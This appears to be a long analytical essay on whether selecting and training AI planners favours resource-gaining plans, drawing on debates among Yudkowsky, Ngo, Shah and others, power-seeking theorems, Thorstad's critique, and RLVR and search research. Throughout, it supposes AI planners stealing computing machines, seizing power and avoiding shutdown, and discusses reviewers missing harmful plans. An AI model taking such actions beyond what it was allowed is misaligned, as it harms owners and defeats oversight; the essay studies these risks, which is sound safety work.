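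Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made a similar claim in November 2021, in an exchange with the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Ngo had suggested building systems that state plans but leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help very little. He argued that any plan people could follow to save the world would also be powerful enough to do enormous harm, whoever followed it, and that a system whose plans were too weak for that would be practically useless. He gave the example of a plan for building molecular machines, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and said nobody could check what all the instructions were for.

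Nate Soares, also of MIRI, added in a comment on Raemon's dialogue that a complete plan for a hard task is usually too long to write down, because every experiment has several possible results and each result needs its own next step. A plan of reasonable length therefore has to include a step like "do some science and digest the results", and somebody or something has to do the reasoning then. If an AI does it, that AI has to be safe, even if the oracle was harmless. Soares allowed that curing cancer might be an exception, because a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

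Other commenters tested his point on chess by discussing whether a perfectly written book could enable a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One, Martin Randall, was sure it couldn't, but he withdrew his general objection after reading about *machine teaching*, in which carefully chosen examples greatly speed up learning. Plans without a reasoning AI in them may therefore achieve more than they first seem to.

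### What Bayes' rule adds

Let *r* be the probability that a resource-gaining plan succeeds, and *s* the probability that an ordinary plan does. By Bayes' rule, the share of successful plans that are resource-gaining is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose that on some hard task, resource-gaining plans succeed 10% of the time and ordinary plans succeed once in 100,000. If one in 1,000 proposed plans is resource-gaining, a hundred million proposals include 100,000 resource-gaining plans, of which 10,000 succeed. Of the other 99.9 million, 999 succeed. About 91% of the successful plans are therefore resource-gaining.

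Now suppose the base rate is one in ten million, with the same success rates. Among a hundred million proposals, one of the ten resource-gaining plans succeeds, as do about 1,000 ordinary plans, so only about 0.1% of the successes are resource-gaining. The two kinds of plan are equally common among the successes when *p* is about *s*/*r*, which is one in 10,000 here. By the rule of three, an owner would need to sample about 30,000 plans without finding a theft to show that *p* is below that level, and 30 million to show that it is below one in ten million.

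The next table applies the formula to four invented tasks.

| Task | Ordinary plans succeed | Resource-gaining plans succeed | Resource-gaining share of successes, *p* = 0.001 | Same, *p* = one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| Moderately hard | 1% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.0005% |
| Very hard | 0.001% | 10% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Very hard, but extra resources don't help | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |

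The last two rows show that difficulty alone doesn't favour resource-gaining plans. If a harder task divided both success rates by 100, the search would take 100 times as long, but the share of successful plans that gain resources would stay the same. That share rises only if the success rate of ordinary plans falls by a larger factor than that of resource-gaining plans.

Wentworth's argument therefore requires *r* to be much larger than *s*, which is plausible for curing cancer, and *p* not to be tiny. His list implies a base rate, but only for a distribution in which plans with short descriptions are common and human values have to be specified from scratch. A language model has learned a lot about human values from what people write. The plan "ask the physics department for time on its machines" may well take fewer bits to describe, in a code fitted to such a model, than a plan to break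 into them.

A system can also be allowed to fail. At the rates in the 91% example, a search limited to 1,000 draws finds no working plan about 90% of the time. A system that may then report failure carries out a resource-gaining plan in about 9.5% of runs, compared with 91% for a system that must keep drawing until it finds a working plan.

In the formula, *p* is fixed, but a hard task can change what a model proposes. In the experiment on shortcuts described earlier, blocking the official procedure made shortcuts about nine times as common, even though nobody had filtered out the failed attempts. An obstacle can thus make resource-gaining plans more common before any selection.

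### From chess to taking over the galaxy

Ngo answered Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
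- take over the galaxy

Ngo thought that the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure for every task on the list, so we can't use that structure to determine whether it works for curing cancer. Ngo is asking, in effect, how *r* compares with *s* for each task.

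A commenter, DaemonicSigil, proposed that a task's danger depends on how hard it is and how closely it is tied to the rest of the world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the whole economy. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level rather than with tasks half or ten times as tricky. DaemonicSigil agreed that nobody knows the threshold, and added that a narrow program that was very good at trading shares might manage even the company. If the company had to sell a real product in an established industry, he thought, only a dangerous system could manage it, since outwitting competitors is similar to outwitting people in general.

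Another commenter, Garrett Baker, argued that chess programs are safe because they operate in a restricted world, where a designer can state the goal completely. For a task in the wider world, he argued, people must be able either to state the goal completely or to verify that the proposed actions have no disastrous effects. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, observed that a person told to win at chess by any means would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game. For a harder task, he said, that person would start by acquiring resources.

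Ngo agreed with most of this but thought it beside the point. A highly capable and strongly goal-directed AI would do undesirable things on almost any task, so its behaviour reveals little about cancer in particular. He wanted to know what the *first* AI able to do a task would be like. Evolution has made people better at building civilizations than at mathematics, and he hoped that early AI systems would be much better at science than at seizing power. He granted that more strongly goal-directed systems might do the task even better, but developers who select for very good performance wouldn't necessarily get such a system.

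If Ngo is right, specialized ability raises *s*. Suppose a system that was especially good at biology raised the success rate of ordinary plans from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, while *p* stayed at 0.001 and *r* at 10%. The resource-gaining share of successes would fall from 91% to 9%. It would fall less if the same ability also made resource-gaining plans more successful, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence and goal-directed agency are closely linked. Ngo was less sure, because evolution selected humans strongly for agency, and he expected that machines could beat humans at many intellectual tasks with much less agency.

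Shah wanted to know how capable an AI must be before its plans become lethal. He pointed out that many precautions raise this level without solving the problem. For example, if a system only states its plans and people carry them out, a plan that would cause extinction has to be complicated enough that those people don't notice where it leads. He thought there was a real chance that such precautions would hold until AI could perform a *pivotal act*, an action that would stop careless developers from destroying the world. He also saw a real chance that the reasoning behind powerful plans would be directed at a good enough goal without much effort from designers. In that case *r* would stay high, but fewer of the plans that acquire resources would be harmful.

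Shah suspected that much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how AI would progress. He expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deeper ones, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change when systems begin to plan by predicting consequences. If progress is gradual, there would probably be many useful tasks for which most successful plans are still ordinary ones, whereas a sharper change might leave few such tasks or none. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would already be dangerous.

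### Finding a good plan among many bad ones

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, accepted that good plans are rare but denied that this is a serious problem. In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, he asked why it matters whether one plan in a hundred is good or one in ten billion. He argued that if people can tell good plans from bad ones, they can train a system to produce the good ones. The two cases are only 7 and 33 bits away from a system that always produces good plans, and he said he would be surprised if training could supply 50 bits but then met a fundamental obstacle.

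Oliver Habryka, who runs the website that hosts the discussion, replied that judging a plan might take ten hours of careful thought. Judging a hundred million plans would then take about 100,000 years. If only one plan in ten billion were good, finding the first good one would take a hundred times longer. Steinhardt answered that reviewers can say more than whether a plan is good or bad. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, so even failed attempts helped train it. Reviewers could also mark the part of a plan that makes it unacceptable.

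Habryka agreed that this would help but doubted that it would work for every problem. With a *hash function*, which scrambles an input into a fixed-length code, anyone can quickly check whether a guessed input produces the right code, but a near miss gives no clue to the answer. Steinhardt didn't think this was typical of machine learning problems. He was 50% confident that the number of bits needed for good plans was between 1,000 and 100,000, and he expected the obstacles to be engineering and cost.

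A third commenter, JBlack, raised the problem of reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If there are a hundred harmful plans for each good one, the reviewer approves 10,000 good plans for each harmful one, but if there are 10<sup>50</sup>, the reviewer approves 10<sup>44</sup> harmful plans for each good one. Steinhardt replied that people can check again and combine several sources of information, but JBlack pointed out that the checks aren't independent.

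In the 91% example, a reviewer who rejects 99% of the successful resource-gaining plans and approves every ordinary one reduces the resource-gaining share to 9%. A second reviewer with the same error rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, reduces it to 0.1%, but one who makes exactly the same mistakes leaves it at 9%. Steinhardt's approach is therefore promising for plans that people can compare and check in several different ways. It offers much less for Yudkowsky's molecular machines, where every reviewer is likely to miss the same thing.

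### Counting goals instead of plans

Wentworth fixes a goal and counts plans, while Turner and Tadepalli fix a set of possible outcomes and count the goals that would lead a system to choose some of them over others. In their Pac-Man example, the three outcomes are being killed by the ghost, the cherry and the apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and together they form an *orbit*, the set of all rearrangements of the system's inputs. A maximizer dies under the two arrangements that assign 10 to being killed by the ghost and survives under the other four.

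The general theorem concerns any decision rule that takes such inputs. Call the smaller set of outcomes *A* (here the ghost) and the larger set *B* (the two fruits). The rule is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if it meets two conditions:

1. There are *n* rearrangements, each of which turns any input that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
2. No two of these rearrangements ever lead to the same input, even from different starting points.

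According to the theorem, at least *n* times as many inputs favour *B* as favour *A* in every orbit. The proof matches each input that favours *A* with *n* inputs that favour *B*, and the second condition prevents the matches from overlapping. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2 because the ghost can swap values with either fruit.

The number *n* can be enormous. In the discussion with Steinhardt, Turner described an agent that changes one pixel on a 100 by 100 screen at each of 50 steps. One opening move ends all further choice, while another leaves (100 × 100)<sup>49</sup>, or 10<sup>196</sup>, possible histories. For every goal that favours the first move, about 10<sup>196</sup> rearrangements of it favour the second. Turner said this applies to goals defined over complete histories of what the agent observes. For other classes of goals, *n* grows only in proportion to the number of options.

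Turner and Tadepalli prove that many rules have the same tendency, including one that picks the worst outcome, one that accepts anything good enough, best-of-*n* and quantilization. But for best-of-*n* and quantilization, the proof assumes that the system is equally likely to propose any outcome.

### How an uneven base distribution can reverse the result

Suppose the base distribution gives death by ghost a probability of 80% and each fruit 10%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 keeps the better half. Even when death is the worst outcome, that half contains 10 percentage points of cherry, 10 of apple and 30 of death, so the player dies 60% of the time. The table compares this with a uniform base. Each row covers two of the six arrangements of values.

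| Value given to the ghost | Maximizer survives | Quantilizer survives, uniform base | Quantilizer survives, uneven base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 20% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

With the uniform base, survival is more likely than death under four of the six arrangements, as the theorem requires. With the uneven base, death is more likely under all six. Survival keeps power in this example, so a base distribution that favours the ghost corresponds to one in which resource-gaining plans are rare.

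Stronger selection undoes the reversal. When *q* is below 0.2, survival is again more likely under four of the six arrangements. Similarly, with best-of-*n* on the uneven base, death is more likely under every arrangement with two draws, but survival is more likely under four with ten draws. Survival would be impossible at every setting only if the base distribution gave both fruits zero probability.

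Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, that the quantilizer result also holds for some uneven bases, provided every outcome in *B* is at least as likely as any outcome in *A*. The condition fails in the computation example if each row of the original table counts as one plan, because scheduling is 900 times as likely as theft.

Turner and Tadepalli also describe a learning algorithm whose limits have the same effect as a restricted base. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was too poor at exploring to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. No choice of rewards can get it to the other rooms, so it isn't retargetable towards them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game and is probably far more retargetable. They speculate that increasingly impressive algorithms will be increasingly retargetable. If so, a system that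 is safe because it never finds the powerful options may lose that protection as it improves.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that power-seeking theorems give little direct support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He mainly criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper and a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues on optimal behaviour, and discusses the retargetability paper only briefly. But his main objections also apply to that paper, because it uses the same kind of counting.

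The 2021 theorems show that, for most goals, the best behaviour keeps options open and avoids shutdown. This doesn't establish that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is what the fear of power-seeking AI requires. The 2021 paper defines power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as the best outcome.

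Another objection is that counting every rearrangement of a goal treats them all alike, although designers choose goals deliberately. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would count against helping her, but nobody would conclude that a reasonably moral agent is likely to harm her. He adds that the theorems describe agents without much moral understanding or motivation, and that they use simple methods that don't even capture human thought to model agents clever enough to overpower humanity.

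Thorstad's most inventive objection is the Dreamland problem. In the 2021 model, being shut down is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few goals favour it. Thorstad replaces this state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

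Defenders of the theorem can accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or the defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, and would value them about as it values shutdown. But then we can infer little about such an agent's choices from the number of states, which also undermines the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown.

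Turner and Tadepalli already grant part of this. They write that their results don't prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power, and they exclude systems that share human interests or aren't retargetable. Wentworth and Yudkowsky can supply what Thorstad finds missing about designers, since both argue that people can't reliably give a powerful system the goal they want. But those arguments need their own evidence, which the theorems don't provide.

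Dreamland also may not be sealed off, because a program that counts sheep runs on a computer that somebody could unplug. An agent that valued counting sheep might therefore secure the computer first. This weakens the easy remedy, but it doesn't answer the point about counting. The number of states in a region depends partly on how finely the modeller divides it. Plans have the same problem, because someone could describe a theft in a thousand slightly different ways and so add a thousand entries to Wentworth's list without making any system more likely to propose theft.

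### Plans that come from habit

Turner himself now criticizes the picture in which an agent searches all plans. The retargetability paper includes a note on his argument that reward changes how a trained network behaves without ensuring that the network pursues reward. He has also argued that real agents generate their plans from learned habits, and that an agent's values influence which plans it thinks of. For example, someone planning her sister's birthday party never thinks of robbing the caterer, so she doesn't have to reject the idea for its low score. If trained systems plan this way, Wentworth's ranked list doesn't describe how they choose, and *p* may be far lower for them than for the space of all plans.

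The reply is that learned habits still amount to a distribution over plans, and this distribution depends on how the model was trained. A language model gets its first habits from human writing, in which scientists apply for grants much more often than they steal laboratories. Further training strengthens whatever led to success. If a developer gave a model the very hard task in the table and trained it on the plans that worked, about 91% of the training examples would show the model gaining resources at a base rate of 0.001, compared with about 0.1% at a base rate of one in ten million.

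## How tree search, repeated refinement and training change the proposals

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can each make a plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the proposal distribution. This limit assumes that the proposal distribution stays fixed, but many systems use the winners of one round to produce the candidates for the next. Each round starts from a distribution in which some kinds of plan are already more common, so the increases multiply. With a limit of ten per round, two rounds allow up to a hundredfold increase, and six allow up to a millionfold increase.

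### Choosing at every step

Suppose a system writes a ten-step plan one step at a time. At each step, a language model proposes four continuations, and a program scores the four partial plans and keeps the best. This takes 40 single-step samples. As with tokens, the base probability of the whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Best-of-4 can make each step up to four times as likely, and therefore the whole plan up to 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, times as likely. Drawing 40 complete plans and keeping the best takes ten times as much text and can make a plan at most 40 times as likely.

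In the computation example, the effect on theft depends on which steps make it rare. In each row of the table, theft has its usual base rate of 0.1% and scores higher than the alternatives wherever the score is informative.

| What makes theft rare | Theft with best-of-40 complete plans | Theft with best-of-4 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One step has a probability of 0.1%, and the rest follow automatically | 3.9% | 0.4% |
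| Each of the ten steps has a probability of about 50% | 3.9% | 53% |
| Same, but the scores for the first five steps are uninformative | 3.9% | 2.3% |

Choosing at every step is therefore most dangerous when a plan is rare because it needs many moderately likely steps. Even then, theft becomes about 530 times as likely, far below the ceiling of about a million, because no probability can exceed one. Only plans that remain very improbable come close to that ceiling. If each step had a probability of 1%, selection would make the plan about 900,000 times as likely, but its final probability would still be about one in 10<sup>14</sup>.

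The last row shows why the step scores must predict the final score. The first step towards theft may be "list every machine on the network", which is also a sensible start to ordinary scheduling. If the scoring program doesn't predict that this step leads to a high final score, selection won't favour it. A program that predicts final scores well will make theft more likely than one that predicts them badly.

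Scoring single steps can also make theft less likely. Suppose the program in the second row always ranks theft last at just one of the ten steps. The system then continues towards theft at that step only if all four candidates do, which happens 6% of the time. The share of runs that end in theft drops from 53% to 3.5%.

### Errors in the step scores

A model that scores partial answers is called a *process verifier*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of small errors in its scores. The goal is to sample from a target distribution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a weight that depends on the answer's final score. An ideal verifier would score each partial answer by the average weight of the base model's completions of it. A system could then sample from the target exactly, one step at a time.

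Sampling step by step can take far less work than sampling complete answers, because the work grows with how much more likely the target makes a single step than the base does, rather than a whole answer. A target that makes each step at most twice as likely can make a sequence of 30 steps about a billion times as likely.

But small errors in the verifier's scores can accumulate. In one of their examples, the base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target allows only strings without a *c*. Suppose the verifier is correct except that it overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%. The system then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which makes a string of a hundred *a*s about 105 times as likely as it should be.

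In another example, the verifier's scores are correct but arrive one step late, so the system samples each step as if it had no verifier. The late scores still show whether the previous step was a mistake, which is useful if the system can go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, an algorithm that can remove its latest step as well as add a new one. It moves randomly through the tree of partial answers, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the verifier. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, it samples complete answers from the target distribution in the long run. It also matched the target distribution better than simpler methods when generating balanced brackets and test cases for Python programs.

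Backtracking corrects mistakes about partial plans, but not errors in the final score. If plans that involve theft get higher final scores, a more accurate sampler will return them as often as the target distribution specifies.

### Learned priors in tree search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network to decide which moves to examine. The network gives each legal move a prior probability *P* and estimates how good each position is. The program then runs many simulations. In each one it moves down the tree of possible games by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest value of

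*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *m*).

Here *Q* is the average result so far after that move, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *m* is the number of visits to the move, and the constant *c* sets how much to explore. After the simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often it visited each one. Training then shifts the priors towards those visit counts, so moves that did well in the search start the next game with higher priors.

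A low prior can greatly delay a move's first visit. Suppose a familiar move has an average result of 0.5, untried moves count as 0, and *c* is 1.25. A move with a prior of 10% gets its first visit after about 30 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.1% after about 160,000. The delay grows with 1/*P*<sup>2</sup>, whereas independent sampling would find the move after an average of 1/*P* draws.

Once the search has tried the move, the prior matters much less. If the result is much better than that of the familiar move, the high *Q* directs most of the later simulations to it, and training raises its prior for the next game. So a move can go from almost never being tried to being dominant with little warning. An engineer who saw no theft in 100,000 simulations of a planner built this way could not apply the rule of three, because the simulations are not independent draws.

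AlphaZero was designed to give unusual moves a chance. Its network began with random weights, so its early priors reflected no human habits, and during training the program added random noise to the priors at the start of each search. A language-model planner begins with very uneven priors over a far larger set of options. Adding noise might help the planner find the better algorithm sooner, but it would also help the planner find plans that involve theft.

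### Refitting the proposals to the winners

The *cross-entropy method* changes the proposal distribution directly. A common version has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of plans, say 1,000.
2. Score them and keep the top 10%.
3. Fit a new proposal distribution to the plans that remain.
4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution and repeat.

If theft always scores highest, each round can make it ten times as common. At that rate, its share would grow from 0.1% to 100% in three rounds, or from one in a million to 100% in six.

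This only works if theft appears in a sample or the new distribution generalizes to it. With 1,000 draws and a base rate of 0.1%, the first batch contains no theft 37% of the time. If the new distribution copies the proportions among the surviving plans, theft then never appears in later batches. In the other 63% of cases, even a single theft makes up 1% of the hundred surviving plans, so the next batch contains about ten thefts and the one after that about a hundred. An owner who repeated the process several times would see some systems that never steal and others that always do.

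Generalization can take the proposals far beyond the early samples. Suppose a plan is a number, larger numbers score higher, and the proposals initially follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top tenth averages about 1.75. If an engineer moves the mean to the top tenth's average each round and keeps the spread the same, the mean reaches 8.8 after five rounds. The original distribution would produce a number that large about once in 10<sup>18</sup> draws. If she also refits the spread to the top tenth, it shrinks by more than half each round, and the proposals settle just below 3, a level that about one original draw in 700 exceeds. She therefore needs to know how the system refits the proposals, as well as the number of rounds, to predict how far they will move.

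How a language model generalizes is harder to calculate. Training one on plans to borrow a colleague's idle machine might also make it more likely to propose using a stranger's. Such effects can spread well beyond the training examples, as in the experiments where narrow fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 models more harmful in general.

Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when scores vary randomly, keeping a fixed percentage of top-scoring plans favours those that score highest when lucky, even if their average is worse. Suppose half the proposals are steady plans that always score 10, and the other half are gambles that score 50 in 15% of trials and 0 otherwise, for an average of 7.5. After one trial each, 7.5% of all proposals have scored 50, so gambles fill three quarters of the top tenth. If the next round's proposals have the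 same mix as that top tenth, about 11% of them score 50 and gambles fill all of the new top tenth. A plan to use stolen machines that usually fails but occasionally scores very high could come to dominate the proposals in the same way. The paper also gives a variant of the method that optimizes the average score.

Agents that exchange messages are not independent samples either. If 1,200 independent agents each had a 0.1% chance of proposing theft, we would expect about one to do so. If the other agents can read that proposal, they may become far more likely to propose theft too.

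### Whether reinforcement learning finds new answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers, so each round of selection changes what the model proposes in the next round, and this repeats thousands of times.

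Researchers disagree about whether this process gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at finding answers it could already produce. Nearly all the evidence concerns mathematics and code, and the experiments below did not count resource-gaining plans. The question still matters for such plans because, if training only makes a model more likely to give answers that the base model already gives at a detectable rate, an engineer can learn a good deal about the trained model by sampling the base model.

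Training gives even rare plans many chances to appear. In one set of experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 1,024 answers at every training step, eight for each of 128 problems. If a model proposed theft in 0.1% of its answers, sampling at that scale would produce about one such plan per step, or about one per thousand steps if the rate were one in a million.

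The usual measure in this debate is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 51%.

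Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared base or instruction-tuned models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by RLVR. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as *k* increased. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RLVR-trained version within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

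With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They also compared six training algorithms. On test problems similar to the training problems, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, raised pass@*k* above the base model's at every *k* tested. An engineer who trains a planner on another model's plans should therefore not rely on samples from the original planner.

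Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can make real gains even when its pass@256 falls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

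They attribute most of the loss to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model succeeds in one of eight attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so further training can't improve pass@256 on that problem, but it can still concentrate the model's answers on fewer approaches. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no correct answers to reward, so training made the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifted probability to other answers.

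The full method, which gives such problems most of the weight, matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on four benchmarks. The gains were at most 0.4 percentage points on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three of the benchmark's 30 problems.

A model can also fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If its chance of success were 0.1% per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore have been rare ones that training made common. Training could also make a rare kind of theft common.

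Training can also make rare solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that problems a model can solve only through repeated sampling are especially vulnerable to this, and proposes keeping the trained model close to the base model on those problems. Whether a rare kind of plan becomes more common or disappears may depend on whether it appears and is rewarded early in training.

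### Longer tasks and combined skills

Tasks with many turns provide better evidence that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches, with the second query depending on the result of the first. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five searches per attempt.

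The base model solved 77 of these questions and the trained model solved 81. Five were solved only by the trained model and one only by the base model, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, both models solved 84, and each solved three that the other missed. The evidence that reinforcement training works better than imitation is stronger. A model trained to copy expert searches for the same 200 training questions solved 73 of the sequential questions. Nine were solved only by the reinforcement-trained model and one only by the imitation-trained model, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

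Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, even though their individual actions were often no better. From the same position, the trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. But after the experimenters inserted a mistake, the trained agent completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model, and the game 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6%. Much of the trained agent's advantage disappeared when the agents had few turns.

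Their analysis of probabilities resembles the calculation for choosing at every step. On a set of terminal tasks, the trained agent's actions were only slightly less probable under the base model than the base model's own actions, by about 2 nats per action on average. A gap of 2 nats is a factor of about 7, which compounds to several hundred million over ten actions. For complete successful runs, including the reasoning text, the trained model's log-probability exceeded the base model's by about 228 nats, or a factor of 10<sup>99</sup>. That figure is for exact transcripts, so much of it may reflect wording rather than how much more likely this kind of run became. But it does show why an engineer can't assume that a long plan is familiar just because each of its steps is.

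Papers also disagree about whether training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, by improving each skill until longer solutions become possible. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples with two parts learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five. Without any combined examples, it made no progress, even though it had the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), training improved performance on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

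Theft also combines ordinary skills, such as finding machines, logging in and distributing jobs. A model that has practised each of these might learn to combine them, especially if its training data contain a few shorter examples. Results on arithmetic can't be used to infer how likely this is, but an engineer who tests only for complete thefts could fail to notice that a model has the component skills.

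### Sharpening a base model without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour its more likely answers, changing only how the model samples might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this by sampling from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power *α* greater than 1 and rescales the results. They reported that base models sampled this way could match or sometimes beat models trained by reinforcement learning. The method was slow because it repeatedly rewrote parts of each answer.

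Lowering the temperature looks similar to sampling from the power distribution, but it treats each token separately. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and "A" has ten equally likely continuations while "B" has only one. With *α* = 4, sampling at the lower temperature produces "A" 84% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution produces "B" more than 99% of the time, because the single answer beginning with "B" has a probability of 40%, while each answer beginning with "A" has a probability of only 6%.

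Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, approximate the power distribution by trying out several continuations of each promising token. They report that this was more than ten times as fast as the earlier method. In several tests on mathematics, code and science questions, it matched or beat what they call one-shot GRPO. (GRPO is a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem.)

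This supports the view that the base models already had much of the ability that training seems to add. The two methods may still produce different answers, since models can reach similar accuracy by solving different problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence from inside a model, concluding that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors.

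How sharpening affects rare plans depends on how many ways each plan can be worded. If each row of the original table counts as one plan, raising the probabilities to the fourth power reduces theft from 0.1% to about one in 10<sup>12</sup>. But suppose theft has only one wording, while scheduling and the better algorithm are each spread evenly over a million. The theft plan is then the most likely single text, and sampling from the power distribution returns it almost every time, even though no score has raised its probability.

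### Coverage collapse and reference resets

In the theory of training, *response coverage* often means the average number of draws needed to find a best-scoring answer, so a lower number is better. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can make coverage exponentially worse even as the average score rises. They call this *coverage collapse*.

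Suppose a model has a 1/6 chance of giving the best answer (score 1), a 4/6 chance of giving a nearly perfect answer (score 0.95), and a 1/6 chance of giving a useless answer (score 0). The average score is 0.8. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind many training methods, changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its score minus the average, that is, probability × (score − 0.8).

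| Answer | Probability | Score minus average | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| Nearly perfect | 4/6 | 0.15 | 0.100 |
| Useless | 1/6 | −0.80 | −0.133 |

The average logit change, weighted by probability, is 0.05. The best answer's logit rises by less than that, so its probability falls. The nearly perfect answer gains more only because it was more common to start with.

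The decline is mild in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of at least 1/6 and becomes so rare that REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to recover it. Best-of-26 sampling from the original model would find that answer at least 99% of the time. REINFORCE has this problem even when it calculates every update exactly, so unlucky samples aren't the cause.

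A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. A strong penalty keeps the model from improving much, while one weak enough to allow a near-optimal result starts to pull the model back only after coverage has become very poor. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in practice when adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

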